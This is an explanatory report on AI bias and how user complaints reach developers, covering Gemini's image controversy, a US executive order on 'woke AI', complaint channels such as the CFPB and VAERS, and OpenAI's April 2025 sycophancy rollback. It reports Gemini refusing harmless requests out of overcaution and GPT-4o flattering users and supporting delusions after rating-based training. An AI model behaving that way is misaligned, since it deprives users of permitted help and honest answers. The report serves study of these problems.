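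Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that users complained Gemini was leaving white people out. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped it from drawing people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that the feature failed because Google hadn't allowed for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range of people, and because the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", according to Michigan Public (2024).

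Google had taken a rule that was reasonable for prompts like "draw a surgeon" and applied it to requests with a factual answer. Other developers could have made the same mistake. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes tests in which instructions to show diverse people made two image models less accurate about who had taken part in historical events.

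### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump cited the Gemini pictures, without naming Google, in an executive order he signed on July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a "destructive" ideology that puts preferred outcomes ahead of truth. His definition of DEI in AI covers distorting facts about race or sex, the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex.

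The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

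In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply Trump's order. His version of the neutrality principle omits Trump's phrase "such as DEI". He said agencies should extend the guidance to image generators "where practicable". The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

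Vought's guidance does require a way for government staff to report biased outputs. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to set up processes for their own users to report outputs that violate the two principles. They must also ask vendors for a way for users to send feedback, though a general inbox is enough. The guidance doesn't require anyone to count the reports, publish them or answer them. It also doesn't require a channel for people who don't use the model themselves, such as an applicant whose application an agency employee uses it to summarize.

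Critics of the order object that judging an output neutral requires a standard, just as judging it biased does. By listing systemic racism as part of an ideology, Trump takes a side on a question that researchers study empirically. Five months before the order, Wang and colleagues had made the opposing case that a system that ignores race also ignores past discrimination and its effects. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that treating groups identically can perpetuate a disadvantage.

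The government can answer that its rules allow a model to report evidence of discrimination and only stop developers from inserting their own politics. That is a fair reading of the two principles, but the definition of DEI makes it less certain, and a cautious vendor might avoid the subject. Trump's examples are also one-sided. An image generator that draws only male surgeons when 30% of surgeons are women also misrepresents the facts about sex, and he doesn't mention that kind of error.

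### What evidence could settle

Wang and colleagues, like Trump, treat the Gemini pictures as a failure to respect facts, though they agree with him on little else about what counts as bias. Disputes about who fought in an army or whom a law covers should be fairly easy to resolve, and developers can test for errors on such questions without taking a political position.

Evidence could also help in assessing anti-stereotyping, which rests partly on the prediction that one-sided pictures affect what people believe or attempt. Researchers could randomly assign teenagers to see pictures in which 0%, 30% or 50% of surgeons are women over several months, then compare how many in each group consider becoming surgeons. If the pictures made no difference, the case for showing a higher share of women than the actual one would be much weaker. For personal advice, researchers could test whether blunter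 answers lead men to behave better or just to stop asking.

Even if an experiment showed that drawing half of surgeons as women made slightly more girls consider surgery, people would still disagree about whether that was worth giving everyone a wrong impression of how many surgeons are women. They would also have to choose which population the images should match, since the share of women among surgeons differs between countries and may be higher among trainees. Testing cannot settle these choices, so a developer should publish the standard it uses for each kind of request.

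Developers can fix the worst cases before people agree on what counts as bias. Three of the six generators that Vandewiele and colleagues tested drew surgeons only as men. Showing more women would make the images both more accurate and less stereotyped, and in Britain both would hold until women made up 17% of the surgeons shown.

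## Why complaints seldom change a model, and when they have

Suppose a woman named Elena asks a chatbot what salary to request for a project manager job, and it suggests $92,000. A male friend with similar experience asks about the same job and gets $98,000. Elena clicks the thumbs-down button under her answer and writes that the chatbot told her friend to ask for more because he is a man.

Elena is fictional, but Born and colleagues' salary tests found gaps in this direction. Her complaint could well be right, but it probably won't change anything.

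### Where Elena's complaint fails

The button sends the company her conversation but not her friend's, so whoever reads it sees only a woman asking about a salary and a chatbot suggesting a plausible one.

Even comparing both conversations wouldn't reveal much. If the chatbot's suggestions to any one person had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $8,000, two answers to the same person would differ by $6,000 or more about 60% of the time.

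The company could find out with a matched-pair test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of $2,000, it would need this many answers for each gender:

n = 2 × 2.8² × (8,000 / 2,000)² ≈ 250

Generating five hundred short answers costs a chatbot company almost nothing, but the test may not recreate the conditions in which Elena got hers. The chatbot may be using earlier chats in which she mentioned her children or said she hates haggling, and the gap may come from those.

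The model may also have changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That is about one every ten weeks, so a complaint that waits three months in a queue may well describe a version that nobody uses any more. A busy engineer who can't reproduce the problem then has a reason to close Elena's report, even though she may have been right.

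The company may not know that Elena is a woman either, unless she says so or her name appears in the chat. It can still run a matched-pair test, because the tester chooses the names. But it can't easily notice that women dislike the model's salary advice more than men do, a pattern that might have prompted it to run the test.

If Elena used a careers service's chatbot that runs on another company's model, the service can blame the developer for how it trained the model, and the developer can blame the service for the instructions it wrote. Both may have contributed, since an instruction to suit the advice to the user's circumstances could widen a gap the model already had. To find out, somebody would need to test the model with and without those instructions.

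If the developer does all this and confirms the gap, it could tell the model to ignore gender, but the model might then do so even when gender matters, such as when a user asks about maternity pay. It could retrain the model on pairs of answers that give men and women the same figure, but this might change other advice unexpectedly. Google's attempt to make Gemini's pictures more diverse had similar unintended effects. The developer could even close the gap by making the model suggest lower figures to men, which would help nobody but would pass any re-test that measured only the gap. A good re-test would therefore record the average figure for each group and repeat the developer's other tests.

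Somebody also has to decide the work is worth doing. A $2,000 gap is about 2% of the salary, and hardly any customer will notice it, let alone leave over it. If the company fixes the problem without telling Elena, she won't know to check whether the fix worked.

### What the feedback buttons record

To report a ChatGPT conversation, a user taps the thumbs-down button, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. OpenAI's instructions don't mention a category for bias or a reply to the user.

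When a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), when people who have turned off activity saving send feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files they uploaded. A complaint about salary advice could therefore also give Google the user's questions about a rash from earlier that day.

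Trained teams review this material for Google, which keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. These human reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers are low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve its models.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user sends feedback, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, along with any preferences the user has set. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. These privacy protections are sensible, but they make bias harder to find, because nobody can check whether the person who complained about salary advice also got worse advice about investing.

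The buttons are even less useful when an organization other than its developer deploys the model. OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' data by default. It says the thumbs-down button in its Playground, a site where developers try out models, appears only if the customer's organization has switched on feedback sharing. A complaint from Elena to the careers service would normally reach the model's developer only if the service passed it on.

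In these documents, none of the three companies discloses how many ratings it receives, how many concern gender or race, or how much weight ratings have in training. None gives an example of a bias complaint that changed a model. The companies could publish the number of bias complaints without helping competitors much.

### How users' ratings helped make ChatGPT worse

The best-documented case of users' complaints changing a chatbot is OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025, though those complaints were about flattery rather than bias. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, in which it also explained how a thumbs-up can affect a model.

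OpenAI takes a model already trained on a huge amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals help determine how the finished model behaves.

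A made-up example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while a signal based on users' ratings gives them 4 and 9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins:

- Frank: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2
- Flattering: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8

If the ratings count for 50%, the frank answer gets 6 points and the flattering one gets 7, so the training now rewards flattery. It does this whenever the ratings count for more than 37.5%.

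The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but it believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI missed the problem before launch. The new version generally did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it released the model based on the users' apparent approval.

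OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the release began.

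In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Users' ratings had thus helped cause the sycophancy that users' complaints helped to end. A thumbs-up mostly records whether a user liked an answer at the time, and people often like flattery. The people who complained had thought about what the flattery might do to them or to others.

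Ratings are an even worse guide to bias. Suppose women told to ask for a salary of $92,000 and men told to ask for $98,000 both give a thumbs-up 80% of the time. Nothing in those ratings would lead training to change either figure, and a company that relied on them would conclude that its salary advice was equally good for women and men.

Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thought any training on thumbs-up data was "risky", according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, take its expert testers more seriously, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early, but it didn't promise to stop training on that data. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when it can't measure them precisely. Its examples were hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. OpenAI didn't mention bias, though it would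 fit the same policy.

### Why flattery was easier to fix than bias

A single screenshot was enough to show the flattery, because people could see a chatbot praising a terrible idea without knowing what it had told anyone else. Many of the examples were also funny or alarming, so people shared them. Dai and colleagues point out that some users invented absurd prompts to see how far ChatGPT would go. Elena's screenshot shows a chatbot suggesting a normal salary, so people would need to see what it told other users to detect any bias.

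The flattery also seemed to affect all kinds of users, and ChatGPT had 500 million of them a week. If one in 10,000 had complained, there would have been 50,000 complaints. A gap in salary advice, by contrast, disadvantages only women who ask about pay, and most of them will never see what the chatbot tells men.

OpenAI both developed and deployed the model, so it couldn't blame anyone else for the flattery. Its own published rules already discouraged flattery, and hardly anyone defended it. People do disagree about bias, and a company that changes its model in response to one group's complaint may get new complaints from another.

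Most importantly, OpenAI could go back to a less flattering version, whereas a salary gap has probably been in a model since its release. Switching to a competitor's model might not help either.

Dai and colleagues compare the flattery with another problem that users reported at about the same time. People described on Reddit how long conversations with ChatGPT had fed their relatives' spiritual delusions. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't be the only cause and reversing it couldn't fully solve the problem. Dai and colleagues found no similarly decisive response from OpenAI. They suggest that the problem was harder to fix, and that long personal stories on Reddit made it look less like a pattern than thousands of similar posts on Twitter would have. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses about OpenAI's internal decisions.

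Bias could occasionally be as easy to fix as the flattery was. If an update doubled the gap in salary advice, the developer could restore the old version while looking for the cause. But the developer would have to measure the gap before and after each update, because users are unlikely to notice a gap growing from 2% to 4%.

### What practitioners told researchers in 2023

Some people inside technology companies want users' help in finding bias but struggle to get their colleagues to act on it. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 such practitioners at nine companies. All 12 worked in the US and had already involved users in testing for bias. The study came out only months after ChatGPT, so it describes an earlier stage of the industry.

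One of the practitioners' main reasons for involving users was to learn what users found offensive and why, which their software for measuring fairness couldn't show. They also knew that their own teams had blind spots. One team had invented imaginary users to help it think about other people's experiences, then realized that a group of white employees had been imagining what Black artists might think.

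Five practitioners also wanted to use what users had said to persuade colleagues. One said that engineers who were confident in their model rarely talked to them until shown what users had said. Another found that data scientists' graphs didn't worry business managers, and that "bad experiences and feedback from the users work way better than numbers".

Yet all 12 also said that they needed clear figures to persuade their leaders and colleagues. When developers asked one practitioner what percentage of users thought the recommendations were bad, the practitioner had only "a complex story" to offer. A product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". The best report would therefore include both a story like Elena's and the rate at which the problem occurs. Measuring that rate requires access to the chatbot and time to test it repeatedly.

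Six practitioners worried about publicity. One described users who had looked for the worst output they could find and posted it on social media instead of reporting it to the company. Another worked at a company that had begun involving users because of bad publicity, and feared that involving them would lead to more. Their fears are understandable, but the April rollback suggests that users go public because it sometimes works.

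Eight said companies prioritize some users' complaints over others'. One expected the business team to put a large group of researchers from a major institution ahead of a single user at a community college, and blamed the difference on "yelling power". Another said business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside the product's original target audience.

Privacy and legal rules made it hard for all 12 to get information about users' backgrounds. One practitioner described a "vicious cycle" in work on language technology for marginalized communities. Data scientists wanted large-scale evidence of a problem before they would approve a study with a new group, but little existed because the company had never treated the group as users.

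Most of these obstacles probably remain, though chatbots' feedback buttons have made it much easier to collect complaints. One practitioner was already asking how to find the valuable reports among thousands. AI models can now help sort them, but the practitioners in Park and colleagues' 2026 study still wanted to know how each finding had come about. A typical product team may also be harder to persuade than the 12 people in the 2023 study, who were unusually keen. Three of them did this work on their own initiative.

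Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security. Someone who finds a security hole often tells the company privately and gives it a fixed time to fix the problem before they publish it. For bias, this would give a company time to run a proper test while leaving the user some leverage. It would work better for a group with a few hundred paired outputs than for Elena, because threatening to publish one screenshot wouldn't put pressure on a company.

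### What organizations did after recorded harms

Incident registers give broader evidence, though mostly of harms that reached the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had begun tagging responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents.

Only five of the 163 were official responses from an organization responsible for the system. Many of the others described what victims, politicians or other people had done. Some quoted companies' answers to journalists or regulators, which often blamed a third party or the user. For example, when a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, the developer replied that its customers could adjust the tool themselves.

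Two of the incidents that got official responses involved bias. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay produced racist and sexist tweets in 2016, and Google acknowledged the problem with Gemini's historical pictures. In both cases the outputs were obviously bad on their own, so the companies could hardly deny the problem. Richards and colleagues found that in the official responses, companies said they intended to improve but didn't explain what they would do differently.

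Richards and colleagues also conclude that knowing who is responsible doesn't make a response more likely. The same organization was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. This is weak evidence, because only 48 incidents had tagged responses, and 33% of those is 16. If responses had nothing to do with whether the developer was also the deployer, a difference at least that large would still turn up more than one time in ten.

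Richards and colleagues' finding about chatbots is more relevant to Elena's careers service. They found no responses from big technology companies in cases where other businesses had deployed those companies' language models.

The count of five official responses in 962 incidents is so low partly because of how it defined a response. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues used a much broader definition. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label what had followed 1,060 incidents in another register, AIAAIC, based on descriptions and news articles. An incident could have several labels.

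| What followed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| A public statement from those responsible | 51% |
| An investigation | 34% |
| The start of legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or a product recall | 11% |
| A penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% |
| A change to the AI's design or development | 11% |
| A change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

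The statements include denials and excuses as well as apologies. After one crash, for instance, Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

Those responsible for AI incidents made a statement about five times as often as companies changed a system's design. The figures are uncertain because a model labelled the actions, and its labels matched human labels only 87% of the time in a sample of 200 incidents. The figures also cover every kind of AI harm, so the rate for gender and racial bias could be higher or lower.

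The 11% figure is probably too high for an ordinary complaint, because these incidents had attracted enough attention to enter a register, and most complaints never do. But companies sometimes fix things without telling anyone, and those fixes wouldn't appear in the register.

Complaints can also lead to legislation when they can't change a system. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-made fake nude pictures of their female classmates. Nobody had identified the developer, so the families had no company to complain to. Richards and colleagues describe how one 14-year-old victim and her mother met with lawmakers, and the state committed to drafting new laws.

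### Did the complaint cause the change?

Xiao and colleagues' figures show what happened after an incident, but the complaints may not have caused it. They mention that LinkedIn revised a name-prediction algorithm to reduce gender bias by using more diverse names. The fix was useful, but we can't credit the complaints without knowing whether LinkedIn would have made it anyway.

This is a serious problem with AI models because developers replace them so often. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names in Gao and colleagues' résumé test, but the models from 2024 or later didn't. Anyone who had complained about GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023 could have looked at the newer models and concluded that complaining works. But the developers might have been responding to complaints, to published research or to their own tests, or they might have changed the bias by accident while improving something else.

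The evidence that complaints changed a model is much stronger for April 2025. OpenAI restored the old version within days, which reversed the behavior people had complained about, and it thanked those who had spoken up. But it was also watching internal signals, and its accounts don't show how long it would have taken to act without the public complaints.

FaceApp discontinued its "hot" filter after users and critics complained that it reinforced racist beauty standards. Companies seldom drop a feature they have just promoted unless something goes wrong, so the criticism very probably mattered. Complaints affected Twitter's cropping tool less directly. They led to a larger test, and the company limited the tool after seeing the results.

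Dai and colleagues note that YouTube publicly addressed the findings of Mozilla's study of regretted videos but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations because of them. A company may want to hide such a connection to avoid lawsuits, or exaggerate it to look responsive. Its internal emails would be better evidence than its press releases, but outsiders rarely see them unless there is a court case.

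Researchers could measure the effect of complaints by using matched-pair tests to find 40 biased behaviors in one chatbot, reporting a random 20 to the developer, and testing all 40 again six months later. If the developer had fixed 12 of the reported problems and 4 of the others, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The researchers would have to keep the other 20 secret until the second test, which would be hard to justify for anything dangerous but should be acceptable for small gaps in salary advice.

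The experiment could underestimate the effect of complaining, because retraining a model in response to the reports might also fix some of the unreported problems. If it fixed all 40, the researchers would find no difference between the two groups, even though the reports had led to the fixes.

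## Who collects the reports and what they do with them

Elena's complaint about the salary advice she got went to the chatbot's developer because the thumbs-down button sends reports there. If a careers service had deployed the chatbot, she could have told the service instead. She could also have gone to a nonprofit or a government agency. Where she reports the problem affects what the recipient can find out and whether it has a reason to act.

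### What each collector knows, can change and may hide

The developer usually knows the most about the system. Dai and colleagues point out that the developer knows when it released each update, can quickly gather more data about a suspicious report, and can change the model itself. If complaints about salary advice doubled the day after an update, the developer could spot the connection at once. But it can define the problem too narrowly, ignore what it finds, or keep the findings to itself. It may prefer not to count bias complaints, since anyone who sued it could use the count as evidence.

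A deployer knows more about the people affected. An employer, for example, knows who applied, what the hiring tool recommended and who was hired. The employer can't retrain the tool, but it can switch it off, change how recruiters use it, or complain to the vendor as a paying customer. But a rejected applicant may sue the employer too, so the employer may not want to find a pattern of bias either.

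An independent body knows little beyond what people report, and it can't change the system. But it has no product to protect, and it can go to the press or support a lawsuit. Its main problem is funding. Dai and colleagues note that foundations pay for many outside audits and that many auditors shut down. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped Uber Eats couriers check whether they had been underpaid, won praise in 2021 and has since disappeared. An independent body can also be biased, since a group that raises money to expose discrimination may be slow to publicize a test that finds none.

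A government can force companies to answer and hand over records, and doesn't depend on grants, but its priorities can change after an election. In a 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the US health department to set up a central record of AI incidents that cause harm, "including through bias or discrimination", as Dai and colleagues note. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Two American public systems, one for financial complaints and one for vaccine side effects, show that the effect of reports depends heavily on what the government does with them.

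### A bureau that forwards each complaint

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees companies that offer products such as mortgages and student loans. When someone complains about one of these companies, the bureau usually forwards the complaint without deciding who is right. The company has 15 days to reply in writing, or 60 if it explains that it needs longer.

The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,000 in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). It sent about 6 million of them to companies, 97% within a day, and the companies answered 99.6% on time. No chatbot developer has published anything comparable about complaints of bias.

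In 53% of cases, though, the company only explained itself. In 37% it did something for the customer other than giving money back, such as correcting a credit report, and in fewer than 1% it gave money back. Companies returned most of the remaining complaints to the bureau, saying they couldn't act on them, often because they suspected the complaints were fraudulent. One credit reporting agency made more than 90% of the roughly 470,000 claims of fraud. It may receive most of the fraudulent complaints, or it may be quicker than its competitors to call a complaint fraudulent.

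Pressure from a government agency seems to help some people. In 88% of the credit reporting complaints, the customer said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. The CFPB's *Four million complaints* quotes someone from New Jersey who had complained to a company for over a year about a debt they didn't owe, then got it resolved within a week of going to the bureau. The bureau chose that example, so it may not be typical.

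A similar system for AI would get Elena a reply from the developer, but perhaps not a useful one. The developer could truthfully say that it never told the model to consider gender, and the complaint would count as closed with an explanation, even though nobody had compared the model's answer to her with its answer to a man.

### Whether the complaints led to enforcement

Dai and colleagues write that, as far as they know, insights from the bureau's complaint database haven't led to any further enforcement or legislation. They blame the emphasis on settling each complaint separately.

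The bureau's own documents suggest that this claim is too strong. The CFPB's *How we use complaint data*, a web page archived in 2016, says staff analyze complaints to help supervise companies, enforce the law and write rules. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The CFPB Can Enhance Certain Aspects of Its Enforcement Investigations Process* (2024) confirms part of this. Enforcement staff used complaints, along with whistleblowers' tips, referrals, market intelligence and examination results, to find possible violations worth investigating. *CFPB Protecting Student Loan Borrowers* (2025), by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, also credits complaints and evidence from the bureau's cases with leading other federal regulators and state attorneys general to act against for-profit colleges.

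The claim could still be right in a narrower sense, because the bureau may use complaints without testing them for patterns. For example, an investigator might open a case after reading twenty angry letters about one lender. None of these documents describes a case that began with a statistical analysis of complaints. Dai and colleagues mention several academic studies that found worrying trends in the same data, so the bureau could probably do more of this analysis.

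However, it would struggle to look for gender or racial bias. Its annual report breaks down complaints by product, region, age and military service, but not by gender or race.

### The bureau's condition in December 2026

The bureau still forwards complaints, but it has nearly stopped bringing cases. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 1, 2026 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the bureau had dropped 57% of its enforcement cases and closed 83% of its ongoing examinations. It had started one new case under its new priorities, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, and a plan to cut the workforce by 67% is in court. Congress has capped its funding at 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Congressional Watchdog Examines CFPB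 Reorganization Efforts*.

In 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Russell Vought, who also wrote the White House guidance on "woke AI", ordered staff to stop work. About 16,000 complaints reportedly piled up, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026). The bureau has since cleared nearly all its complaints from that year, but News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) found that fewer people were getting relief while complaints rose.

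For bias, the biggest change is that the CFPB no longer uses the legal theory of disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025*. The bureau will still forward Black borrowers' complaints about a lender's software, but it won't use that theory against the lender.

In August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing what people write in their complaints, along with its charts of the data. It argued that the accounts are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and needlessly harm companies' reputations. A consumer group replied in NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* that the public had lost data it could use to hold companies accountable.

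Complaints can still show where to look, and the bureau uses them that way. According to its *Annual Performance Report FY25*, the CFPB reviewed complaints as part of its work on "debanking", in which banks refuse or drop customers for reasons such as their politics.

The bureau justified ending publication by calling it "entirely discretionary", while promising to keep meeting its legal obligations. A legislature setting up a similar system for AI should therefore explicitly require by law whatever it considers important, such as analyzing complaints for racial patterns and publishing the results.

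### A vaccine system that looks for patterns

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run, collects reports as possible early warnings. Patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers can report a health problem after a vaccination, and VAERS accepts every report without assessing whether the vaccine caused the problem. Experts review serious reports and investigate further when necessary, according to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination*.

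RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, is the best example of the system's value. By July 1999 the system had received 15 reports of infants whose bowels had become blocked after vaccination. Jake Scott, a doctor, writes in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that the government recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the vaccine was withdrawn. Probably no one would pause a chatbot after 15 complaints that it gives women worse financial advice.

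VAERS doesn't record how many people got each vaccine, so analysts usually can't use it to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Instead, they compare vaccines with each other using disproportionality measures. *A signal detection method for temporal variation of adverse effect* describes these measures as a common way to find warning signs when there are too many reports for anyone to read.

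The same approach could work for hiring tools. Suppose a collector has 1,000 complaints about one tool, of which 80 allege racial bias, and 20,000 about all the others, of which 400 do. The ratio is:

(80 / 1,000) / (400 / 20,000) = 8% / 2% = 4

Complaints about this tool are four times as likely to allege racial bias as complaints about competing tools, which is a good reason to test it. Unlike the test on pooled reports about one system, this comparison doesn't require knowing who was screened, but it needs complaints about many competing tools. One developer won't have those, so there is a strong argument for an independent or public collector.

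The ratio can also mislead. If the tool crashed and lost people's applications, it might get 3,000 more complaints that had nothing to do with race. The share alleging racial bias would fall from 8% to 2%, and the warning would disappear even though the tool was no less biased. It therefore helps to use more than one measure and to check the results against other evidence. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of a nerve disorder, counted something as a warning sign only if four measures agreed. Several of the signs it found in 21 years of reports were consistent with independent studies.

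Collectors can also have an interest in finding more harm. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes changes to VAERS that the US health department, led by the vaccine skeptic Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced in October 2026. The changes include paying doctors who report suspected side effects. Scott welcomes making the form easier to use, but objects that the payments will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not more people are injured. A bias reporting system that paid for each complaint would have the same problem.

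### Three collections about specific systems

Deployers and independent groups have also collected reports about particular systems. None of the three projects below was mainly about gender or race, so they are better evidence about those who collect reports than about bias.

In 2025, a hospital system studied its clinicians' feedback on an AI scribe. The researchers could see the clinicians' own descriptions of mistakes, what the scribe had written, and how clinicians had edited it. They grouped recent comments by topic and found kinds of error that might endanger patients. They didn't correct for differences in how clinicians gave feedback. They also analyzed the comments only after collecting them, so they wouldn't have spotted problems as the comments arrived.

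The hospital was well placed to do this because it could warn its staff without waiting for the vendor to fix anything. It also wanted accurate notes, as did the people reporting. An employer whose applicants accuse it of discrimination is in a very different position.

Mozilla, a nonprofit with no control over YouTube, used its browser extension, RegretsReporter, to collect reports of videos that users regretted watching. Some of the videos YouTube had recommended broke YouTube's own rules, which made the findings harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, but YouTube never disclosed any resulting change.

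FairFare, the project on rideshare pay, didn't depend on the companies' cooperation, because its figures helped drivers organize and influenced legislation. It grew out of an earlier project, DriversSeat, and Dai and colleagues aren't sure anyone ever used the data DriversSeat gathered. A small project may not last long enough to use the reports people send it.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Who may report | What it records | Are reports aggregated? | Who must act? | Does the reporter hear back? |
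|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's thumbs-down button | Users | The conversation and any comment | Ratings can feed into training | Nobody | No reply promised |
| WeAudit | Users of an image generator | Prompts, pictures, the harm and a suggested fix | Users compare and discuss them | Nobody | Other users can comment |
| Twitter's 2021 bias bounty | Contest entrants | Code and an explanation of the harm | No, judges scored each entry | Nobody | Through the judging |
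| FLARE-AI | Anyone | A flaw in a general-purpose system | Not centrally | Nobody | Up to the recipient |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a source | An alleged harm and who was involved | Grouped by event and counted | Nobody | Can see any published entry |
| AlgorithmWatch's form | Anyone | Discrimination by any algorithm | Not compared with everyone affected | AlgorithmWatch promised to investigate | Up to AlgorithmWatch |
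| EU AI Office's form | Anyone with grounds to complain | How a company broke the AI Act | No duty to do so | The Office must consider it | Gets a reference number |
| US agencies' "woke AI" process | Agency staff | Outputs that break the two principles | No duty to do so | No fixed duty | No duty to reply |
| CFPB | Customers of financial companies | The complaint and the company's reply | Partly | The company must reply | Yes, usually within 15 days |
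| VAERS | Anyone | The vaccine, health problem, age and gender | Yes | Experts review serious reports | Possibly, if experts follow up |
| Hospital's scribe feedback | Clinicians | Comments, the scribe's text and edits | Yes, by topic | The hospital, by its own choice | Through advice to staff |
| RegretsReporter | Volunteers with the extension | Videos they regretted watching | Yes | Nobody | Through published findings |
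| FairFare | Rideshare drivers | Pay data | Yes | Nobody | Through the statistics |

Of the channels in the table, only the CFPB makes companies answer complaints, and it doesn't systematically look for gender or racial bias in those complaints. Most of the projects that do look for patterns have no power over the companies.

### Which collector suits which harm

If a single output is plainly bad, such as a headshot that makes an Asian woman look white, the report should go to the developer, which can reproduce and fix the problem fastest. An outside body should keep a copy, to stop the developer from quietly discarding reports it dislikes, and set a deadline for an answer. The CFPB's record suggests that companies can meet such deadlines even with millions of complaints.

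An independent or public body should collect reports of rejections by hiring or lending software, because it can compare tools and has less to lose from finding a pattern. If the employer or lender provides applicant numbers and single-use codes, the body can also test each tool separately. Giving copies to two bodies, such as a regulator and a university, would be safer, because one change of government couldn't then end the analysis. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, since it comes from vaccines and rideshare pay.

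A deployer is a good collector of reports when the fault harms it as much as the person reporting it. For example, a school that finds a chatbot giving a one-sided account of Hawaiian history has little reason to hide the problem, and its teachers can correct the account in class the same day.

Who collects the reports matters much less for small gaps in advice like Elena's, because there will be so few reports. A developer or an outside tester should look for these gaps with matched pairs of prompts.

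### A trial of the different collectors

A trial could test whether the number of people who report an unfair decision depends on who collects the reports. Several large employers that use the same hiring tool would add a reporting link to their rejection letters. A third of the rejected applicants, chosen at random, would get a link to the employer's form, a third to the vendor's, and a third to an independent body's. Random assignment makes the three groups alike on average, including in how often the tool's decisions are unfair to them, so any difference in how many report would come from the collector and not from the amount of harm.

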